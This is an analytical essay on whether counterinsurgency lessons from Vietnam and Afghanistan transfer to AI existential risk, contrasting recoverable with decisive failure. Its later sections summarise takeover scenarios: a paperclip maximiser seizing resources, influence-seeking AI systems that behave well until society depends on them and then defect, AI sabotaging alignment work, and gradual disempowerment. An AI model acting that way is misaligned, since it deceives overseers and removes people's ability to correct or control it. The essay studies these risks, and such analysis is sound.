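# Recoverable attrition and decisive failure: how far the lessons of counterinsurgency apply to AI risk

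## Counterinsurgency and the comparison with AI risk

An insurgency is an organised, usually armed struggle by a non-state group to overthrow a government or take control of territory from it. Counterinsurgency is the military, political and economic effort to defeat one. The United States lost long counterinsurgency campaigns in Vietnam and Afghanistan to far weaker opponents. People who work on the risks of advanced AI face a superficially similar problem, because their effort is also long and they don't agree on what winning would mean. Some of them have borrowed the idea of a "theory of victory" from military strategy, and counterinsurgency is an obvious place to study what happens to a campaign without one.

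Two differences make the comparison doubtful. A foreign army that loses a counterinsurgency war can usually go home and do better in the next one, while people who lose control of an AI system far more capable than themselves may not get another chance. Insurgents also want political power, which an AI system may have no use for.

### Insurgents, host governments and intervening powers

Official definitions of insurgency have changed. According to a comparison by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 2006 edition of the American field manual defined an insurgency as a movement aimed at overthrowing a government. The 2014 edition, the US Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies*, defined it as organised violence and subversion meant to "seize, nullify, or challenge political control of a region", which describes an activity and doesn't mention a government. NATO's *Allied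 Joint Doctrine for Counter-Insurgency* (2023) defines it in terms of groups that seek to bring about or prevent political change by persuading or coercing the population. All three definitions include a political aim. NATO treats the contest as a competition over which form of government the population regards as legitimate. Insurgents can win it without outfighting the army, by setting up a rival administration, sometimes with its own courts, and waiting for people to support or at least tolerate it.

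Insurgents may face both a host government, which is the local government they are trying to replace, and an intervening power, which is a foreign state that fights on the host government's behalf. Only the intervening power can leave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Counterinsurgency* (2018) describes two common ways for the United States to become an intervening power. Either a partner government asks for help, or American forces topple a hostile government and then have to build a new one and restore security. In both cases, the US Army holds that the outcome depends mainly on the host nation and its people, and that outsiders cannot make up for a government that is corrupt or lacks the will to fight.

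In Vietnam the United States supported the South Vietnamese government against a communist insurgency that North Vietnam directed and reinforced with its own army. *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* (Clemis, 2025) describes how the United States tried to win in combat while North Vietnam tried to sway American public opinion. The last American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975.

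In Afghanistan the United States overthrew the Taliban government in 2001, helped set up another and spent twenty years defending it against a Taliban insurgency. By August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul, the United States had spent $145 billion on reconstruction and $837 billion on fighting, according to *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a retrospective by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR).

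### Attrition and the theory of victory

In an older picture of war, one decisive battle destroys the enemy's main army and settles the outcome. Attrition instead wears a side down gradually through many losses, none of which settles the outcome alone. A side can lose soldiers, money or the willingness to go on, and in Vietnam the two sides targeted different ones. Clemis quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 1969: "We sought physical attrition; our opponents aimed for our psychological exhaustion."

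The Tet Offensive of 1968 is the standard example. Communist forces attacked all over South Vietnam and suffered a crushing military defeat that badly damaged the southern insurgency. Clemis nonetheless counts Tet as a long-term strategic victory for Hanoi, because its shock helped turn American policy from escalation to withdrawal. He also retells a possibly apocryphal story in which an American colonel tells a North Vietnamese officer in 1975 that North Vietnam never beat the Americans on the battlefield. The officer replies that this may be true but is irrelevant.

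Clemis argues that winning battles did not win the war because Americans habitually ran military and political efforts separately and favoured the military one. The Hoover Institution's *Tactical Victories. Strategic Success* (2025) gives a nearly opposite diagnosis, blaming limited aims, unclear objectives and too much restraint, and recommends overwhelming force. The remedies differ, but both accounts describe a war in which nobody had a sound explanation of how success in the field would produce the political result.

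A theory of victory is meant to fill that gap by explaining what winning would consist in and why the chosen actions should bring it about. In 2012 Kevin Benson, a retired US Army colonel, asked the strategist Eliot Cohen what he meant by the phrase. Cohen's answer, which Benson printed in a 2023 article on Ukraine for the Modern War Institute at West Point, was "why do we think this will work?" Benson turned this into a sentence for planners to finish: if the United States commits force in accordance with its strategy, it will be victorious because... Ordinary planning can leave out that reason. A staff could fill in the US Army's columns for ends, ways, means and risk without giving any reason to expect that these means will produce those ends. Cohen wanted the definition kept this simple because no theory accounts for everything the other side is likely to do.

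### How the term reached AI governance

Katzke and Bullock brought the term to a wider AI audience in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. They also rely on the term existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

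Their definition is more demanding than Cohen's. A theory of victory needs an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, AI poses only a negligible existential risk, permanently or at least for as long as people need to plan their future carefully, and people still have their options open. The strategy has to be plausible, so it can't depend on every AI company stopping voluntarily. Hoping for luck doesn't qualify either, because the strategy has to specify what somebody should do. Together, the endgame and strategy should hold up under different assumptions about how fast AI advances and how hard it is to make safe, so in practice a good theory may be a set of conditionals that match each scenario with an endgame and a way to reach it.

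Whether a yearly risk is "negligible" depends on how it adds up over time. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, independently, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any fixed *p* above zero. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in the same series, gives the example of a 1% yearly risk, which comes to about 63% over a century. The total stays below 100% over all future time only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, a risk that started at 1% and halved every year would add up to just under 2%. Katzke and Bullock are a little imprecise on this point. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years, but a constant risk with an expected time of 1,000 years still means nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe per century.

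US Army doctrine lists "defeat or contain an insurgency" as the end to pursue, and a state can live with a contained insurgency for decades. On Katzke and Bullock's account, however, containing AI risk at a steady level eventually leads to losing.

They set out three candidate theories and do not choose among them.

- **A moratorium.** International agreement stops AI development beyond some threshold. This would take unprecedented coordination and tight control over computing power.
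- **An "AI Leviathan".** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces the limit on everybody else. Mistakes in its construction might be impossible to correct.
- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments and developers push protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones and keep them ahead. Private companies have weak incentives to do this, and it is often hard to tell in advance which uses will turn out to be protective.

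Others have adopted the vocabulary. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a unit of an AI governance course, includes the post in its readings. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe "pathways to victory" that avoid three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI systems, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

One commenter on the post objected that a theory of victory cannot work for AI at all, because such theories come from studying what has failed in warfare and there are no AI failures to study. This seems wrong about the concept, since anyone can ask Cohen's question about a first attempt. But the lack of past failures is a serious problem for evidence, because the answer then has to rest on abstract reasoning or on cases from other fields.

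Katzke and Bullock take their cases from nuclear weapons, which they call the richest precedent. After 1945 Einstein argued for a world government and Bertrand Russell for an American monopoly on the bomb, proposals that look a lot like the moratorium and the Leviathan. But Katzke and Bullock also point out that nuclear weapons carry no intrinsic risk of existential accident, whereas loss of control is one of the main dangers with AI. The nuclear record also lacks the finished failures the objector asked for, because no strategy has yet failed through nuclear war. Counterinsurgency has such failures, and official inquiries have examined them.

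### What makes the comparison attractive

SIGAR reports that the American purpose in Afghanistan kept changing. It was first to eliminate al-Qaeda, then to defeat the Taliban, to deny terrorists a haven, to build Afghan forces that could do so, and to make the Afghan government legitimate to its citizens. Officials planned for the short term and staff rotated out every year, and SIGAR describes the result as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts". The US Army's own standard is an end state acceptable to the host government, the population and the governments that send troops. AI governance has at least as many parties to satisfy, including companies, rival states and the public, and they have not agreed on an end state either. Katzke and Bullock suspect that some of them are already pursuing incompatible theories of victory without having said so.

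American agencies in Afghanistan counted a project as a success if it completed its tasks, whether or not it helped with any larger goal. SIGAR calls this the risk of "doing the wrong thing perfectly". AI safety work is open to the same mistake. A laboratory can pass its tests, fix the flaws it finds and publish the results while the overall chance of catastrophe rises. Katzke and Bullock add that a measure against one threat can undermine measures against another.

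Counterinsurgency and AI risk are less alike in duration. A counterinsurgency may last twenty years. The dangerous period of AI development could be much shorter, but the security that is supposed to follow it has to last for centuries.

### The argument against the comparison

No single published work seems to make the full case against the comparison. The following argument, which has four premises and a conclusion, combines points from military doctrine and writing on AI risk.

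1. An intervening power that loses a counterinsurgency can withdraw, learn and try again.
2. Humanity might get no second attempt after losing control of a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or group of them, far more capable than humans and pursuing aims its makers did not intend.
3. Some lessons of counterinsurgency work only for someone who can repeat the attempt.
4. Some work only against a political opponent, meaning one that seeks to change who rules or on what terms, and competes for people's support.
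5. So a lesson transfers unchanged to AI risk only if it needs neither repeated attempts nor a political opponent.

Premises 1 and 2 rest on the distinction between recoverable and decisive failure. A failure is recoverable if the same actor survives with the means to try again, and decisive if it can make no further attempt, whether the failure came quickly or slowly. The United States' failure in Afghanistan was clearly recoverable. Rahmati (2026), in *US Congress Extends Afghanistan War Commission's Mandate by One Year*, reports that Congress gave its bipartisan inquiry into the war more time, five years after Kabul fell. The premise is only that such a power *can* learn from failure, and it may not do so. SIGAR notes that after Vietnam the US Army disbanded most of its active-duty civil affairs units and turned away from counterinsurgency.

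On AI, Katzke and Bullock quote the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who writes that once people develop superhuman general-purpose systems "there is very unlikely to be any going back". Others speak of a "first critical try", the first time that failing to give an AI system the intended aims would be decisive.

Iraq illustrates premise 3. Clemis credits the tolerable outcome there to trial and error, adaptation and some luck, but trial and error is poor advice for anyone who may get only one attempt. NATO's doctrine illustrates premise 4. Under that doctrine, counterinsurgents should address the population's grievances, and even a successful campaign only changes the balance of power between the parties, who must still negotiate a political settlement. This advice assumes an opponent with political demands and supporters it could lose.

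Premise 4 matters only if a misaligned superintelligence might not be a political opponent, and the argument assumes this. Even then, it could be an adaptive opponent, a wider category that includes anything that changes its behaviour in ways that defeat one's measures, whatever its motives. Clemis quotes Clausewitz's remark that war is directed at something that reacts, and this would still apply to such an opponent.

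The conclusion sets only a necessary condition, so a lesson that needs neither repetition nor a political opponent could still fail to transfer for some other reason, such as the speed of events. It also covers only lessons that transfer unchanged, so a lesson that depends on second attempts might still help people who can arrange to make their early attempts where failure is survivable.

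## What a failed counterinsurgency leaves intact, and for whom

The claim that an intervening power can lose, learn and try again covers two situations. An army may do badly for years and still turn the same war around, or it may lose the war, go home and do better in a different one. There is much more systematic evidence about the first situation than the second, but most of it concerns governments fighting on their own soil, so it is weaker support for a claim about foreign armies.

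### Recovering during a war

*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), a study by Christopher Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, was written for the US Department of Defense. It covers the 30 most recent insurgencies that had both begun and ended, all between 1978 and 2008, excluding coups. Each conflict had to be between a state and a non-state group and kill at least 1,000 people, with a yearly average of at least 100 and at least 100 dead on each side. An analyst read the English-language histories of each war and divided the war into two to five phases. For each phase, the analyst marked 76 factors as present or absent, such as whether the government provided basic services in the areas it held.

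The analyst counted a war as a government win if the government stayed in power, kept the country whole and made no major concessions, and as a loss if it fell or lost control of a breakaway region. Many wars ended in between, and the analyst counted those as wins for whichever side the outcome favoured. On this scoring, governments won 8 of the wars and lost 22, although 9 of the losses were mixed outcomes that favoured the insurgents.

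Most of the winners had been losing at some point. Only Senegal and Croatia had the upper hand in every phase, while Peru, Sierra Leone and Uganda had it only in the last one. Peru's government at first treated the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, as a police matter. It then sent in the army, whose indiscriminate violence did little to help. The government began to change its approach in the late 1980s, and RAND counts the war as won by 1992.

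The study sums this up as "poor beginnings do not necessarily lead to poor ends". Its counts support a slightly stronger claim, that knowing whether a government was ahead partway through a war seems to have been almost no help in predicting whether it would win. The 30 wars had 56 phases before their decisive ones. Insurgents came out ahead in 30 of these phases, and the government still went on to win the war after 9 of them (30%). The government came out ahead in the other 26 and went on to win after 7 (27%). These percentages are rough because several phases can come from the same war.

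RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) extended the work to 71 insurgencies between the Second World War and 2010. The team excluded twelve from its main analysis, eleven because they judged that the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome whatever the army did, and one because it had no clear outcome. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 wars and lost 31. The pattern of recovery held in the full set, where insurgents had the upper hand in 32 of the 58 earlier phases of wars that governments eventually won.

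Recovery was slow, however. Both studies used a scorecard that subtracts the number of harmful practices and conditions from the number of helpful ones. Among the governments that won, the median war lasted another 69 months, or nearly six years, after the score turned clearly positive. The durations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 95 months around a mean of 101. These figures cover only winners, so a government with a newly positive score can't use them to estimate its chance of winning.

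In 2010 RAND advised the Department of Defense that being unprepared for counterinsurgency was a smaller risk than being unprepared for war with a near-equal power. A counterinsurgent who starts badly has time to adapt, whereas losing to a near-equal "could be unbearably costly for the nation". The advice to be patient with early failure was therefore never meant for every kind of war, which bears directly on the comparison with AI.

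### How much weight the studies can bear

The scorecard separated wins from losses perfectly in both studies. In the first, every winner scored +5 or more and every loser scored 0 or less. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the 2010 scorecard had 27 items for 30 wars, and the team chose the items partly from earlier writing on counterinsurgency and partly from patterns in those same wars. The team also revised the list between studies. The 2010 scorecard marked a campaign down if its main force was an external occupier. That item was gone by 2013, when the larger set of cases showed that governments with outside military support won almost as often as those without.

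The analysts also knew how each war had ended, and it is easier to judge a government incompetent when you know it fell. A second analyst for each case might have caught some of this bias, but RAND considered that too expensive and accepts that some of its judgements about whether a factor was present are probably wrong. It also accepts that some factors may be results of winning. For instance, people feel safer where the government is already beating the insurgents. RAND therefore makes no strong causal claims in the study, and *How Insurgencies End*, its separate study of 89 insurgencies, also warns that its findings are correlations.

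The choice of cases also matters. Only finished wars qualified, which leaves out some of the longest. Outside powers were the main counterinsurgents in three of the first 30 wars, and they lost all three. In 28 wars in the 2013 set, a major power sent forces to help the government, but in 13 of those it sent only advisers, special forces or air power.

The finding about poor beginnings is also limited because, by definition, the government survived every phase before the last. The phase counts show that governments that survive a bad period often recover, but they are much weaker evidence of how often governments fail to survive one.

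For *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (2013), Paul, Clarke and colleagues asked a panel of experts to apply the scorecard to the war in Afghanistan as it stood early that year. The panel found eight good factors and six bad ones, for a score of +2. That matched the lowest-scoring winners in the historical record, although none of those winners had as many bad factors. The panel doubted that the Afghan government and its forces could keep up several of the good practices after foreign troops left, and the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

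This does not refute the scorecard. Paul and colleagues had warned that a perfect fit to past wars did not guarantee good predictions, and Afghanistan's score may well have fallen after 2013. But the perfect fit is to the decisive phase of each war, and nobody in 2013 could know whether Afghanistan had reached that phase.

### What the United States did with its second chance

The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan without losing any of its own territory. Its army survived both wars, and its officers could still work out what had gone wrong and write new doctrine. A state can recover in this way from a failure that kills many of the people it sends to war. In its final report, SIGAR (2026) counts more than 2,450 American service members among the tens of thousands of people killed in Afghanistan, and more than 20,700 among the injured.

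Other intervening powers have survived defeat in a similar way. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and fought insurgents there for the next decade before withdrawing in 1989. RAND scores the war as a loss for the counterinsurgents, but adds that Vietnam achieved many of its more modest long-term aims in Cambodia.

After Vietnam, the United States was slow to use what it had kept. The manual that shaped its counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan came out in 2006, 31 years after the fall of Saigon. In between, according to RAND, the military establishment treated insurgency as a lesser problem that forces built for two major wars could also handle. Cassidy, an army major who studied Russia's wars in Afghanistan and Chechnya, describes a cultural preference for "big war" in the US Army. Officials and researchers have worked harder to record the lessons of the recent wars. RAND's *Improving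 Strategic Competence* lists several, including that a military campaign needs a political strategy behind it. In a speech in Berlin, SIGAR (2023) said that the United States had attempted three large reconstruction efforts in 50 years and expressed confidence that it would attempt more. SIGAR was due by law to close on 31 January 2026.

American officers disagreed about whether relearning counterinsurgency was the right use of a second chance. John Nagl, who helped write the 2006 manual, had concluded in his book *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife* that the British army succeeded in Malaya because it learned as an organisation, and that the American army failed in Vietnam because it did not. In a 2006 article, Nagl and Paul Yingling argued that the US Army would become more adaptable only when adaptability was the surest way to promotion.

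Gian Gentile, an army officer and historian who had commanded a unit in Baghdad, thought the familiar story of an army that flounders, finds the right methods and then wins was largely a myth, in Malaya as well as in Iraq. In his view, better methods could not rescue a war with an unsound strategy. He also feared that an army focused on counterinsurgency would lose the skills it needed to fight a capable conventional enemy.

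The historical evidence in the RAND studies leans towards Nagl, who was one of the reviewers of the 2013 report, because governments that adapted won more often. But the studies can't show that adapting caused the wins, which Gentile disputes. Afghanistan is also a difficult case for Nagl, since the army had its new manual there for most of the war. He could reply that the fault lay with the Afghan government rather than the manual, but if the manual's method works only with a good local partner, it isn't much help to an army that can't choose one.

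Gentile's worry about what to prepare for resembles RAND's own point about war with a near-equal power, though RAND thought planners should also consider how much more often counterinsurgencies occur. But if a country can survive losing one kind of war and might not survive losing another, it has good reason to prepare for the second kind first, even if it is rarer. The army's choice after Vietnam was therefore less foolish than it looks, although the army neglected counterinsurgency much more than this argument justified.

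The first premise therefore holds, but the American record gives little reason to assume that an intervening power will use its chance well.

### What the host governments lost

South Vietnam and the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan both ceased to exist, so neither government could write new doctrine. The Afghan republic fell on 15 August 2021, when President Ashraf Ghani fled and the Taliban took Kabul.

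SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) dates the collapse to just under four months beginning in April 2021, but finds causes that go back to the founding of the republic. The 2001 agreement that set up the new political order excluded the Taliban, and the resulting system concentrated power in the presidency. Corruption was endemic. Repeated fraud discredited elections so badly that turnout in the last presidential vote was only about 10%. Then the United States negotiated with the Taliban without the Afghan government, and the February 2020 agreement encouraged the Taliban to seek victory on the battlefield. After nearly two decades of attrition, they gained control of half the country's 419 districts in roughly two months from April 2021.

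The first cause SIGAR lists is that Afghan leaders did not believe the Americans would really leave. Three US presidencies had wavered on withdrawal, and officials in Kabul hoped for some other arrangement and were unprepared when none came. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that the United States withdrew its on-site maintenance contractors in May 2021, which left fewer Afghan aircraft able to fly. The army relied on those aircraft for supplies because it could not move its stockpiles quickly enough by road. Units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water.

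The United States could survive the defeat because it could leave, but its departure helped to make the defeat final for the government it left behind. Thirteen years earlier, in *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations*, Jones (2008) had criticised planners for concentrating on what outside forces could do, when the local government would have to win in the long run.

SIGAR found that the ministries of finance, health and economy and the central bank still carried out some basic functions under the Taliban, who largely kept lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs. The failure was decisive for the republic as a political actor, but the country and much of its administration continued under other rulers.

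Some overthrown governments also come back. RAND lists the Afghan war of 1996 to 2001 as a loss for the government, which was then the Taliban, and twenty years later they ruled again. The Khmer Rouge, whom Vietnam drove from power in Cambodia, rebuilt themselves with Thai support into a significant insurgency, although they never regained the government. Both movements stayed organised and had help from across a border. Jones describes how the Taliban and other groups established a sanctuary in Pakistan. Losing the capital is therefore a decisive failure only when no organised remnant has both the means to continue and somewhere safe to do it.

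### Limited and total wars

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Mack (1975) argues that the stakes in such wars are uneven because the insurgents can't invade the foreign power's homeland. They can't threaten its survival, while it may already be occupying their country. The war is therefore "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the outside power.

Mack argues that the outcome follows from this difference. A country fighting for survival puts the war ahead of everything else, while a limited war has to compete with other claims on money, soldiers and political attention. Even at the height of the Vietnam War, American troops there made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. As losses rise with no end in sight, people at home ask why they should bear them, and the quarrel does further harm. To win, the insurgents need only avoid defeat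 for long enough while they keep inflicting losses. In Algeria the French broke the rebels' network in the capital, and the rebels never regained the military initiative, but France still gave up the war within four years.

If Mack is right, premise 1 and the long list of lost campaigns have a common cause. An outside power can survive losing, which is a large part of why it loses. He allows for exceptions, since how limited a war is depends on what the outside power thinks it would lose. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it saw important security interests at stake.

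Mack writes about insurgents and foreign powers and says little about host governments. His closest case is European settlers, such as the French in Algeria and the whites in Rhodesia. He argues that if the mother country leaves and the settlers hold on by themselves, the conflict stops being asymmetric and both sides fight for survival. He expects such settlers to be in many ways a more formidable enemy than the foreign power was. The same reasoning should apply to a host government, which also stands to lose everything.

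The historical record gives this extension only partial support. Rhodesia's white rulers gave up power in 1980 despite their stake in keeping it, and the Afghan government hardly fought as though its survival depended on winning. This was not unusual. RAND found 17 wars in which the government or its forces lacked commitment, and the insurgents won all of them. Part of the explanation may be that the people who run a government can leave the country, as Ghani did. For an official with money and a visa, the war is closer to a limited one, even if the state's survival is at risk.

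### Whether humanity has anywhere to withdraw to

The fall of Kabul in August 2021 was a recoverable failure for the United States and a decisive one for the Afghan republic. With it, the Taliban recovered from their own defeat in 2001. Whether a failure is recoverable therefore depends on whose failure it is. The first two premises' contrast between counterinsurgency and AI holds for intervening powers but not for host governments, which have always faced decisive failure.

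In most AI failures, the company or state responsible is somewhat like an intervening power. A company can withdraw a faulty system and release a better one, and a legislature can amend a law that did not work. If humanity lost control of a misaligned superintelligence, humanity would be much more like a host government. People live where the contest would take place, and they would have no separate homeland where they could study what went wrong.

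Nobody is forcing humanity to build such a system, so it still has an intervening power's freedom to stay out. The governments in Saigon and Kabul had no such choice about the insurgencies they faced. But this freedom exists only before the failure, so it can help people avoid losing control but can't help them recover it afterward.

Humanity would be worse placed than a host government in two respects. It would have no foreign refuge like Pakistan or Thailand in which to regroup, so it probably could not return to power as the Taliban did. It also has no patron to fly in supplies, though this means it cannot be abandoned as the Americans abandoned Kabul. Afghan civil servants kept their posts because the new rulers still had a state to run. Whether a misaligned superintelligence would have any comparable use for people depends on its goals.

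The difference might help in one respect. Afghan officials could hope to escape the consequences of their government's failure, whereas the head of an AI company could not expect to escape human extinction. Private interest and common survival ought therefore to be better aligned in the case of AI, but they may not be in practice, because people act on the danger they perceive. Mack held that an outside threat unites a society only if its members think it endangers the whole group and believe that resistance is a real alternative to surrender. Many people doubt that advanced AI threatens everyone, and some who accept the danger think that nobody can stop its development. For both groups, safety has to compete with profit, national advantage and the benefits AI may bring.

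Humanity could therefore be as exposed to defeat as a host government, yet give AI risk only the divided attention that an intervening power gives a war. Something similar happened in Kabul, where the government had everything to lose but kept planning as if the Americans would stay.

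## Speed of failure and possibility of recovery

The United States and the Afghan republic lost the same war over the same twenty years, but only the United States could try again. A slow defeat is therefore not always recoverable. Describing the difference between counterinsurgency and AI risk as "attrition versus one decisive failure" conflates how fast a failure happens with whether anyone can try again afterwards. A failure can be fast or slow, and recoverable or not, which gives four combinations.

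| | Another attempt possible | No further attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The "flash crash" of 2010 | Sudden takeover by a misaligned superintelligence |
| **Slow** | The American defeat in Afghanistan | Gradual loss of human control over society |

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* cites the flash crash as a sudden accident. Automated trading set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices, but most prices recovered the same afternoon.

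The fast and final case has no precedent for humanity as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system seizes computing power to help it make paperclips. The extra computing power makes it better at seizing factories and energy supplies, and each step leaves people less able to intervene.

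The slow and final case is harder to accept, because gradual trouble normally leaves time to fix it.

### How a slow failure could be final

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told two stories of AI failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure over a short period, but not much better at anything else. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn that way to help Bob work out whether he should. Over time, police forces get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they leave those to AI systems as well. There may never be a moment when most people agree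 that something has gone wrong, since many of them really are getting richer.

In Christiano's second story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to gain it. They do useful work until society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they all failed together. At that point they no longer have a reason to behave well. He expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures set off many others. It would follow a long build-up but happen suddenly, much like the fall of the Afghan republic.

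The second story gives a better reason to think the loss would be final. In the first, millions of systems that each pursue some simple measure resist reform, which makes it hard but perhaps not hopeless. In the second, capable systems act to keep their influence, and nobody can remove them.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden, "decisive" existential risks from "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse that it can't reverse. She uses "decisive" to refer to speed, but humanity can't recover in either case, so both would be decisive failures in the sense of premise 2.

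Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Before the attack, society had recovered from one local setback after another while becoming more fragile overall.

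Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last, and the world did recover from the pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard by requiring anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible to explain why realistic ways to recover would stay closed. Christiano's second story meets that standard better than the 2040 scenario, in which the survivors might still rebuild.

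A failure can also become irreversible long before it is obvious. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it the intended aims. Rival developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might then take years, but nobody could prevent it. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence over several years, in which case any single date for the point of no return is only an approximation.

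### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of a failure that is both slow and final. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation even if AI improves only step by step and AI systems never coordinate to seize power. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

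Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on the fact that none of these systems can run without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, so one that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

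AI could end this dependence without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI systems decide, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers falls behind its rivals. As wages shrink, people matter less as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

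Remedies in one area can do damage in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation.

People could lose much of their influence before they suffered from it. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than they are today while their share of influence keeps shrinking, and a growing economy could hide the shift in power. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

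Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as "effectively irreversible" but don't give a threshold beyond which it would be. They expect one because the usual way of recovering from bad government would stop working. Every oppressive regime so far has needed people, which left those people some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Workers whose labour nobody needs can't put pressure on anyone by striking, and a state with automated security forces might stop a revolt before it began. People would pass the point of no return when they lost the means to take back what they had given up. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an earlier obstacle, which is that people find it harder to resist developing AI further as they build it into their private lives and the economy.

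This is a good case that recovery would become harder, but a weaker one that it would become impossible. Evidence from present-day AI use cannot settle the question either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in real conversations with AI systems, such as when a system distorts a user's view of reality. It treats the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a more permanent and structural form of the problem.

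### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. He doubts that competition would also disempower the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies, because they are few enough to coordinate and could ask truthful AI systems for advice. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, all humans losing power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

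If he is right, the possibility of recovery again depends on whose failure it is. The few leaders still in charge could change course, but everyone else might have no more say than in the original scenario and would have to rely on the leaders' goodwill.

Davidson also questions whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. He thinks they would probably either solve most of the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and in the second case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

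The objection most relevant to second attempts is that a gradual failure gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work until the problem starts to appear. This resembles the intervening power's habit of adapting as it goes, and it could work for a while. But people would have to notice the problem, agree about it and still have the means to act. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday use of AI may get less attention than a single catastrophe because they are harder to see.

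When Davidson tries to build the strongest version of the argument himself, he imagines that most people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and that they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Careful investors keep some control but become a shrinking minority. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. It also weakens his case for waiting, because the people in it have plenty of time and don't use it.

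Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by a technology also organise against it. English textile workers protested against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these movements often had little lasting effect, so they are stronger evidence that people will resist than that their resistance will succeed.

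His point about differences between countries matters more for recovery. The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently and may adopt it at different speeds, so they might not all lose control together. Humanity could then regroup in a region where people remained in charge, as the Taliban did in Pakistan. A sudden takeover would probably leave no such refuge. But a region that held back on AI might fall behind economically and militarily, as Christiano and Kulveit et al. both warn, and then it might not hold out for long.

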